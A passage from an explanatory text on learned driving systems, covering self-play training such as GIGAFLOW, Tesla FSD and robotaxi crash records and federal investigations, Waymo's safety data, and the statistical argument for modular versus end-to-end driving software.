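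This raised the success rate to 95.2%, about the same as training in the generative world model, with a nineteenth of the computation per simulated drive. The closed-loop tests also ran in a world model, but the new method had not trained in one, so it is unlikely to have succeeded by exploiting flaws in the generated images. The evidence is still narrow because the planning data came from 13.2 kilometers of downtown driving.

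The imitation stage produced a new case of causal confusion. The planner learned to slow down when the car's acceleration showed that the driver had begun braking, instead of responding to the scene. To prevent this, the researchers set the acceleration input to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

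## Learning to drive by self-play, from 2018

Most systems that combined rewards with imitation still learned much of their driving from people. Some researchers claim that a car can learn to drive well from a reward and practice, with few or no human recordings.

### A reward of distance without a takeover

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve tried this on a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera on the roof. It drove on a 250-meter stretch of private road. The network received the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and set the steering and a target speed. It started with random weights and no demonstrations.

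The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took control or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The total reward therefore grew with the distance the car covered without a takeover.

The network's actor chose the actions, and its critic estimated how much future reward each action would bring. Software added random variations to the actor's choices so that the car tried different things. After each attempt, the safety driver put the car back in the lane while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds adjusting the network. If an attempt ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the safety driver could cancel it.

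| Policy | Training attempts | Training time | Takeovers in a 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 0 |

The method in the last row used another network that had learned to reduce each image to a short list of numbers. The table gives each method's best result on the road where the car trained, which is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other roads. ALVINN needed only about five minutes of human steering before it could follow unfamiliar parts of a road.

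Kendall and colleagues point out that the reward becomes less informative as the car improves. In the fastest training run, the car drove 195.5 meters in 11 attempts, which gives about 55 failures per kilometer to learn from. At PilotNet's highway average of one takeover every 500 kilometers, 55 failures would take 27,500 kilometers. The reward also didn't include a destination, and a policy could raise it by avoiding difficult turns. Wayve used imitation for its next step, training a network to follow route commands in city traffic and testing it over 35 kilometers of public roads (*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, 2019).

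### GIGAFLOW

Crashes in a simulator are harmless and cost little, but the simulator needs other drivers. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the vehicles, which react to one another, unlike the cars in a log replay. At first they drive at random and crash often. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

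Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took self-play much further than earlier work. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, built at Apple, runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. In one hour it simulates 7.2 million kilometers, or 42 years of driving. A full training run takes under ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometers, nearly 180 times the distance in the Waymo demonstrations that Baniodeh and colleagues used. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million kilometers, which puts a full run below $8,000.

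The simulator is this fast partly because it draws no images. The policy, a network with about 3 million parameters, receives the positions, sizes, directions and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users directly from the simulator, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights. It doesn't receive the other drivers' destinations. From these inputs, it picks one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

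Most simulated driving is monotonous, like most real driving. The researchers therefore compared the outcome of each action with the critic's prediction and discarded the actions for which the two were nearly equal. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. Pomerleau's buffer had dropped the images with the smallest errors for much the same reason.

The road users start at random places on eight maps with 136 kilometers of road, which the software stretches, flips and distorts into 128 variants. Each one has to reach a random destination. The reward has nine parts:

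- reaching the destination and the points on the way
- collisions
- leaving the road
- harsh acceleration
- position and direction in the lane
- forward progress
- reversing
- crossing a stop line at a red light
- time spent moving

The weights of most parts differ from driver to driver. The reward for a collision, for example, is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where *v* is the speed in meters per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a collision costs the most cautious driver 4 points and the most reckless one 1 point, while reaching a destination earns 1 point. Each driver knows its own weights but not those of the others, so the policy has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic.

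Vehicle size also varies, from 0.8 to 7 meters in length, so one network learns to control road users from pedestrians to large vehicles. When only the size changed, a narrow vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

Nobody demonstrated these behaviors, but the engineers still made many decisions about driving. They kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, because a policy that values early rewards more than late ones may run a long red light. They also watched videos of rare failures, corrected errors in the simulator, and repeatedly retrained the policy.

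### GIGAFLOW's results on other people's tests

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy on variants of CARLA's maps, using no data from nuPlan or Waymo, and then tested it in CARLA, in nuPlan and on Waymo's recorded scenes.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 driving score | 92 | 83 (rule-based expert) |
| nuPlan score, reacting traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 (diffusion planner) |
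| Waymo scenes, collisions | 0.43% | 4.59% (behavioral cloning) |
| Waymo scenes, road departures | 0.43% | 1.11% (behavioral cloning) |

In CARLA, GIGAFLOW's policy read the true positions of other road users, so the fair comparison is with the privileged expert that TransFuser++ learned from, which the researchers reran. GIGAFLOW's lead on nuPlan is small. The Waymo result is the most striking, because the cloned policy had learned from that dataset and still collided ten times as often as GIGAFLOW's. However, the cloned policy stayed closer to the human drivers' recorded paths, with an average displacement error of 2.26 meters against 5.87 for GIGAFLOW's.

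The researchers examined all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymo scenes and judged that their policy could have avoided five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the car the policy controlled, or the scene began with a collision. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of every case.

The GIGAFLOW researchers also ran a long test in which copies of the policy, all set to drive cautiously, shared the road only with each other. For this test, the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements. The cars averaged 3 million kilometers between incidents. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers, but they drive under different conditions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

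Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated driving resembles human driving. A model generates many possible continuations of a recorded scene, and the score reflects how probable the real movements are among them. Under the 2023 rules, GIGAFLOW scored 0.619, the best imitation model in the comparison 0.659, and recorded human driving 0.722. That is surprisingly close for a policy that had never received human data, but a policy that leaves every road user standing still scored 0.501 and matched GIGAFLOW on the collision part of the score. On speed, GIGAFLOW scored only 0.26, while the best imitation model scored 0.43. In GIGAFLOW's simulations, a simple program controlled the pedestrians, and adding random noise to every position raised the total score by about 0.02. The score is therefore better evidence that GIGAFLOW avoids unlikely crashes than that it drives like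 a person.

### Two safe conventions that don't mix

Self-play became known through games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that driving is probably different, since both drivers can do well or badly together. A strong chess strategy works against any opponent, but a driving agent that excels among copies of itself may be dangerous among people.

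Suppose two cars meet head-on on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its own right or its own left. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and each earns 1 point. If they choose differently, they end up on the same side and each loses 1 point. When a share *p* of drivers keeps right, the average rewards are

$$\text{right: } 2p-1 \qquad \text{left: } 1-2p$$

If 55% of cars keep right early in training, keeping right earns 0.1 on average and keeping left loses 0.1, so training moves every car to the right. The reverse happens if 45% keep right. Both groups end with a perfect score and no collisions. But a car from the left-keeping group would crash every time it met a driver who keeps right, and testing it only against its own copies would not show this.

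An engineer can add a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and GIGAFLOW's reward penalizes driving against a lane's direction. But drivers also rely on many unwritten conventions, such as how large a gap to leave or who goes first where a road narrows. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, add that agents facing only copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

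Copies of a policy can also come to depend on each other's cooperation. GIGAFLOW's designers tried to prevent this by occasionally blinding up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and making up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce their results with open software, as a step toward driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The researchers changed parts of the training process, and their policies fell short of GIGAFLOW's performance.

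### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a small amount of human data to choose among conventions. They trained a reference policy by behavioral cloning on 200 Waymo scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(o_t,a_t)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

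Here *r* is 1 for reaching the destination and otherwise 0, τ is the reference policy, π is the new one, and λ sets the strength of the human influence. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much their action probabilities differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{a}\tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the reference policy keeps right on the unmarked road with probability 0.9. A new policy with the same probabilities has a difference of 0 from the reference, and one that keeps left with probability 0.9 has a difference of 1.76. With λ at 0.06, the left-keeping policy loses about 0.11 points at that step. Both conventions earn the same reward, so a small penalty is enough to favor keeping right.

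They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first with copies driving all the cars, then with one car among replayed human drivers.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | Destination reached among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

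Policies trained by self-play alone collided three times as often with replayed humans as with copies of themselves, as expected from the argument from conventions. Adding human data nearly halved the collisions with replayed humans. On the training scenes, it also reduced the average distance from the human drivers' paths by about 60%, while the share of cars reaching their destination fell by only 1%. Driving more like humans therefore reduced performance very little here, although the policies' rate of road departures among replayed humans rose from 7.0% to 9.3%.

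The reference policy drove poorly by itself, and even replaying the recorded human actions in the simulator took the car off the road in more than 12% of the scenes. The policies trained with the reference policy left the road in only 2–4% of training scenes, so the reward evidently corrected many of these errors.

All of these collision rates are far too high for real roads. Two years later, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of practice instead of 140 million. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Interest in such simple rewards extends beyond self-play, as in *CaRL: Learning Scalable Planning Policies with Simple Rewards* (2025).

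| Human data | At-fault collisions | Road departures | Drives completed without either fault or any other collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds in tests where the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. Using 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. But adding human data also more than doubled road departures, and the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. In the researchers' example, the policy trained without human data squeezes through a narrow gap, while the one trained with it waits for the other vehicles to pass.

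Even the policy without human data caused few collisions, but it probably learned part of the convention without any demonstrated actions, because the recordings supplied every car's starting position and destination. A car that starts in the right-hand lane and has to reach a point farther along it has little reason to cross to the left. The result may therefore weaken the argument from conventions less than it seems to.

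*TerraZero* argues against using human data as an anchor because it ties the policy to recorded behavior and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behavior during self-play.

### From object lists to cameras and real streets

A real car is not given the exact positions of other road users. *Pictura* (2026) uses self-play with simulated drivers that have a camera-like perspective view. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds simple images to PufferDrive, an open simulator, and runs at 50,000 driver steps per second on one processor. Reinforcement learning with a large camera network still took too much computation, so the researchers trained the network with a version of DAgger during self-play. They report that its driving carried over to real images after they modestly adapted its perception.

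*TerraTransfer* (2026) also trains a camera network from a self-play teacher. The teacher uses nuPlan's maps but none of its recorded movements, starting positions or destinations. This removes the hidden help that recordings gave in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, though the maps still show each lane's direction. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a policy to that city.

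*DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner trained by self-play that ran on a small fleet of vehicles and drove in dense traffic on a public city street. Its training used scenes and destinations from recorded drives, but not the human drivers' actions. On the car, separate software detected other road users and mapped the lanes. The training had included output from real onboard perception to prepare the planner for detection errors. The demonstration video shows that a policy trained this way can control a real car, but not how often it fails.

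Real traffic is also the only complete test of whether a car follows driving conventions, because neither replayed nor simulated drivers react to the car as people do. Such a test takes a long time, since a self-play fleet would have to drive at least 2.5 million kilometers without a police-reported crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than the average American driver.

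## End-to-end driving on public roads, 2024–2026

Cars trained by self-play have hardly begun to drive in real traffic, while networks trained mainly on human driving have covered billions of miles there. Almost all of those miles were at Level 2, with a human supervising, so their crash rates reflect both the software and the driver. Only miles driven with nobody at the wheel show how the software drives by itself, and Tesla, which has the most supervised miles, has driven few without a driver.

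### Tesla's learned planner

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Until 2024, FSD used neural networks mainly to find lanes and other road users, and a largely hand-coded planner chose the path. Version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, replaced that planner on city streets with a network trained on millions of clips of human driving. TMTPost reports that the code shrank from 300,000 lines to 2,000. Tesla moved highway driving to the new design later.

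When a learned planner makes a mistake, engineers have no rule to correct. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated an early version of Tesla's end-to-end driving system in a live video. The car was waiting at a red light to go straight, and it began to move when the arrow for left-turning traffic turned green. Musk braked and said the fix was to train the network on more clips of such junctions.

The network in Tesla's cars now runs 36 times a second, according to the account by 天天值得买 of the June 2026 talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy. Besides the next steering command and acceleration, it predicts several things that people can inspect:

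- which parts of the space around the car are occupied, and how they are moving
- road users, traffic lights and signs
- lanes, road edges and speed limits
- how likely other road users are to interact with the car
- a reason for the decision, in words

These outputs resemble UniAD's intermediate tasks, but the model produces them alongside the driving commands. In Elluswamy's example, construction blocks the road ahead. The model's stated reasoning is that it can't go straight because of the barriers and should turn left because the detour sign points that way. He presented such outputs as an answer to the complaint that end-to-end networks are black boxes. In Manalu and colleagues' experiments on other driving models, however, changing a model's stated reasoning often had little effect on its path.

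In an October 2025 talk, Elluswamy described a world model, trained on recordings from Tesla's fleet, that simulates the views from all the car's cameras. Engineers can run a new driving network in an old recording to see whether it would avoid an earlier failure, or add a hazard that the original driver never met. He said the simulator could also be used for reinforcement learning. Tesla has not disclosed how much of its customers' software comes from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation.

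### What supervised mileage can show

In his June slides, Elluswamy reported that FSD averaged 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 699,000 for the average American driver, a factor of 7.3. In the same slides, the factor was smaller for each type of road, at 5.9 on highways (8.9 million miles versus 1.5 million) and 5.7 on other roads (2.9 million versus 505,000).

The advertised overall factor is larger because a greater share of FSD's miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla's figures imply that this share was about 64%, compared with about 42% for the average driver.

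The remaining factor of almost six doesn't measure the software either. Customers choose when to switch FSD on, and they prevent some of its crashes by taking over. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it. The national average also includes older cars with fewer safety features.

Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, used federal crash reports to count crashes in which airbags deployed and Tesla's driver assistance was in use. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* reports 414 such crashes off highways and 536 on highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% and 160% from a year earlier. Motorhead says these increases outpaced the growth in miles. Some of the rise per mile comes from a shift in where FSD is used. The share of its miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%, which at Tesla's own crash rates would raise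 the overall rate by about 7%. The counts also cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, including the older and simpler Autopilot, so they can't be divided by FSD's mileage alone.

The same difficulty affects the reports of deaths:

- A Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, as Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported.
- Two fatal crashes involved Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes, and Tesla had the reasons removed from the public reports, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.
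- Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified another three deadly crashes in federal records.

Driver assistance was on in all of these cases, but the public information doesn't show whether it was Autopilot or FSD, so it is unclear how many of the deaths involved the learned planner.

### Rolling stops and speeding

At a stop sign on a quiet street, many American drivers slow down and roll through, although the law requires a complete stop. Tesla first put this habit into its software as a rule. According to the company's recall report of early 2022, a test version of FSD could pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph under these conditions:

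- the driver had chosen a setting that allowed it
- the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- the car could see well enough
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car stopped. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the option with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the option had caused.

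A planner that learns from people can pick up the habit of rolling through stop signs without a rule that permits it. Musk said of version 12 that very few drivers stop completely, and that Tesla had to find clips of those who do. Suppose 98 of 100 drivers roll through at 3 mph and two stop. A network trained on squared error would learn to pass at the average speed, 2.94 mph, and training it on a million drivers in the same proportions would not change that. To make the network follow the law, engineers have to change the proportions by choosing which demonstrations it learns from.

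The two methods differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone who read the 2022 report could see the speed and conditions under which the car would break the law. To measure the behavior of a network trained on selected clips, an outsider has to drive the car past many stop signs.

Human drivers also speed, and Tesla promised while seeking approval in the European Union that its cars would exceed the limit by no more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. In tests in Belgium and Denmark, the cars sometimes had trouble reading speed limits and signs, and one drove onto a bicycle path in Copenhagen.

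In the United States, a petitioner has asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

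### Fog, glare and red lights

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. Because FSD then relied on cameras alone, the company added software that was supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in depth. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or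 never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved warning system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

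The warning system adds something that human demonstrations can't easily supply. A person driving into low sun may still see the car ahead when glare hides it from the camera. The recording then pairs an obscured image with sensible driving, with no sign that the image was inadequate.

The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a fairer calculation of crash rates, and for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Little of the evidence is public. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

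NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among about 2.9 million cars, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common violations were running a red light and moving into an oncoming lane. Six reports describe cars that entered a junction on red and crashed, at least some after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a change.

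A car that stops for a red light and then drives off has evidently detected a reason to stop. It may drive off because of causal confusion, meaning that the model learned to respond to the cars in the next lane instead of the light. Those cars usually start moving when the light turns green, so their movement predicts the driver's action almost as well as the light does, except where one lane has its own arrow. NHTSA has not named a cause, and perception errors could produce the same behavior.

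By December 2025, complaints had reached 62. Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency gave Tesla until February 23, 2026 to answer its questions. In March, Electrek counted this case, the visibility case and an inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting as three simultaneous federal investigations. By then, NHTSA had not ordered a recall in either driving case.

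### Driverless taxis in Austin

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, in Model Y cars with an employee aboard who could intervene. The company had tested the service on its own staff over about 15,000 miles. In January 2026, it began removing these safety monitors from some cars.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By September 22, Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis in Texas, 67 of them Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys, according to TMTPost.

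Remote operators still drive Tesla's robotaxis in some circumstances. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crasheses that happened while they were in control. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the operator who took over sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. At other driverless services, remote staff usually advise the software but don't drive the car.

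Tesla's early robotaxi record comes entirely from cars with human monitors. The cars had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. By mid-January 2026 the total was 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to an Electrek analysis cited in Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. In December 2025, Tesla changed its report on a July crash from property damage only to an injury requiring hospital treatment.

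| Drivers | Human aboard who could intervene | Miles | Miles per reported crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis to mid-January 2026 | Yes | about 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Waymo | No | 127 million | 98,000 |
| American drivers, police-reported crashes | – | – | about 500,000 |
| American drivers, with an estimate for unreported crashes | – | – | about 200,000 |

The human rows are a poor comparison for the other two because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that a private driver would not report to the police. Some of these contacts are other people's fault. In one of Tesla's 14 crashes, a bus hit a stationary robotaxi.

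Tesla and Waymo report under the same federal rules, so their rows are easier to compare, but Tesla's 14 crashes are too few to estimate its rate precisely. Given chance variation alone, its true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and Waymo's rate is just inside that range. Tesla's monitors probably prevented some crashes, and its remote operators either caused at least one of the 14 or nearly caused a crash in the same period.

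### The 380,000-mile claim

On July 22, 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026: *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Federal crash reports have no category called "notable", so outsiders can't directly check the claim against them.

Even if the fleet had no crashes of any kind, the distance would be too short to show that it is safer than a person. Suppose crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is e<sup>−*rN*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean record:

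$$e^{-rN}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Three crashes in 380,000 miles is one per 127,000 miles, about four times the human rate of police-reported crashes. An average American driver would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash. To show that its cars crash less often than human drivers, Tesla would need about 1.5 million miles without a police-reported crash, as would a self-play fleet. To show the same for deaths, which occur about once per 91 million miles with human drivers, it would need about 270 million miles without a death.

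Tesla's Cybercab had eight reported crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 8 km/h (5 mph) or less (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. Calculating a crash rate for the driverless service would require the number of driverless miles in the same months.

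### Wayve, comma.ai and the Chinese carmakers

Wayve wants to supply one learned driving system to many manufacturers. It trains its network on recorded driving from its own cars and partners' fleets, and uses generated video for situations missing from the recordings. It has tested the system with safety drivers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In April 2025 Nissan announced that it would put Wayve's software into a supervised system from its 2027 financial year, and two months later Wayve and Uber announced plans for driverless trials in London. Test drives in many cities are evidence that the network adapts to unfamiliar roads, but they don't provide a crash rate.

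comma.ai, which also learns from its customers' drives, sells a device that they fit to their cars themselves, and they must watch the road while openpilot is on. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, ranked openpilot first among 17 driver-assistance systems in 2020, with 78 points, against 69 for Cadillac's system and 57 for Tesla's Autopilot. Part of its lead came from a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The test predates the company's use of a world model for training, and it rated how well the system assists a driver, not how often it crashes.

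In China, XPeng, Huawei and Li Auto moved to learned planners for supervised city driving in 2024. Li Auto said that it takes demonstrations from the small share of its customers whose driving it scores highly, and that it had trained on 10 million clips by early 2025. Tesla needed the same kind of selection for complete stops, but Li Auto applies it to drivers. Huawei added a separate safety network to catch dangerous outputs from its learned planner.

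In July 2025, the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi published an unusually large independent comparison of 36 models in staged highway hazards, such as a construction site at night and a vehicle that suddenly cut in. Two Teslas did best, avoiding a crash in five of six situations, while many Chinese models failed most of them. The test covered only a few emergencies and did not measure how often cars encounter them. Each car faced each hazard only once, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

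A crash in March 2025 showed how little time a supervising driver can have to react. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached a lane closed for construction. According to Xiaomi, the car warned the driver, who took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within the next few seconds. Three people died. The following month, the Chinese government told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance.

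### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides the best benchmark because its cars have covered by far the most miles with nobody at the wheel. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, driven up to January 2025, with police data on human drivers in the same areas. They adjusted the police data for unreported crashes.

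Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

These numbers have a firmer basis than Tesla's. No human driver was in the car to prevent crashes, the comparison accounts for where the cars drove, and Waymo publishes the underlying data. However, Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and matching human and robotaxi driving involves many choices. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports. It covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

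The record is still too short to settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Over the 127 million miles in the table above, average American drivers would have been in about 1.4 fatal crashes, so one death more or less would greatly change the comparison.

Waymo has also had to correct faults that don't show up in its crash rates. It recalled its software in February 2024, after two cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes. It issued further recalls in June 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and in May 2025, after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025 it announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. Austin's school district reported that this had continued after an earlier software update meant to prevent it.

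## One network or separate modules

Tesla and Waymo also disagree about how to build driving software, a debate older than either company's driverless taxi service. In April 2016, the same month NVIDIA published its steering network, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua published a mathematical argument against training a whole driving system as a single network. Both worked at Mobileye, which then supplied Tesla's image-recognition software.

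### The arithmetic of rare failures

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) considers a car that keeps its lane on a highway and adapts its speed to traffic. An end-to-end network learns to do this from pairs of sensor readings and driving commands. In a modular system, one part detects vehicles by camera, another detects them by radar, and other parts combine the detections, find the lanes and decide what to do.

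Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base their argument mainly on testing. Suppose engineers want to know whether a finished system fails in at most one situation per billion or in two per billion. Even the worse system fails on average only once in 500 million situations, so a much shorter test will probably show no failures in either case. The engineers therefore need about a billion test situations, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

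The number falls sharply if a crash requires several parts to fail at once. Suppose the car hits the vehicle ahead only if *T* detectors all miss it. The probability *P*(*g*) of that failure then has a limit:

$$P(g) \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} c\,P(z_t)$$

Here *P*(*z*ₜ) is the probability that detector *t* misses the vehicle, and *c* measures how much the misses tend to coincide. If they are independent, *c* is 1. With three detectors that each miss one vehicle in a million and *c* at 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

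Engineers then need to measure only each detector's miss rate, which can be much higher than the failure rate they want for the car. If three detectors each process 18,000 examples without a miss, and *c* is 1.1, the combined failure rate is below about one in a billion with 95% confidence, according to the paper's formulas. Showing the same for an end-to-end network takes about 12 billion examples. Ignoring constants, the end-to-end test needs the number of examples for one detector raised to the power *T*, so the paper calls the difference exponential.

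Modules also learn more from each image. A detector learns from every vehicle in view, while a crash depends only on those in a dangerous position. If a vehicle is dangerously close in one image in 1,000 and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, it misses a dangerously close vehicle in one image in 10 million. This assumes that dangerously close vehicles are no harder to detect than others, which is reasonable because they look larger and because unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead.

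### Two gaps in the argument

The value of *c* matters most. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one vehicle in a million is missed by both. But if low trailers are hard for both to detect, the camera may miss one in ten of the vehicles that the radar misses. Then *c* is 100, and one vehicle in 10,000 is missed by both.

Ruling out shared failures by testing takes a lot of data. To show that the camera misses at most one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the radar misses, engineers need about 3,000 radar misses. If the radar misses one vehicle in 1,000, that takes about 3 million examples, as many as they would need to test the two detectors together without assuming anything about how they fail. The modular approach therefore saves data only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the parts fail in different circumstances.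 This is more plausible for a camera and a laser scanner than for two networks that read the same image, so the result is at least as good an argument for different sensors as for separate modules.

The other gap is in the estimate of how often the whole car fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure rates of the modules, double the sum, and add the probability that the car fails even though every module worked. They compare this last kind of failure to a tire exploding and assume that it almost never happens. But engineers build modules only for hazards they have thought of. If a truck is carrying switched-off traffic lights, the vehicle detector can correctly report a truck and the light detector can correctly report lights, and the car may still brake for no reason. Supporters of end-to-end training consider such cases the main problem in driving.

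### Extra outputs and pretraining

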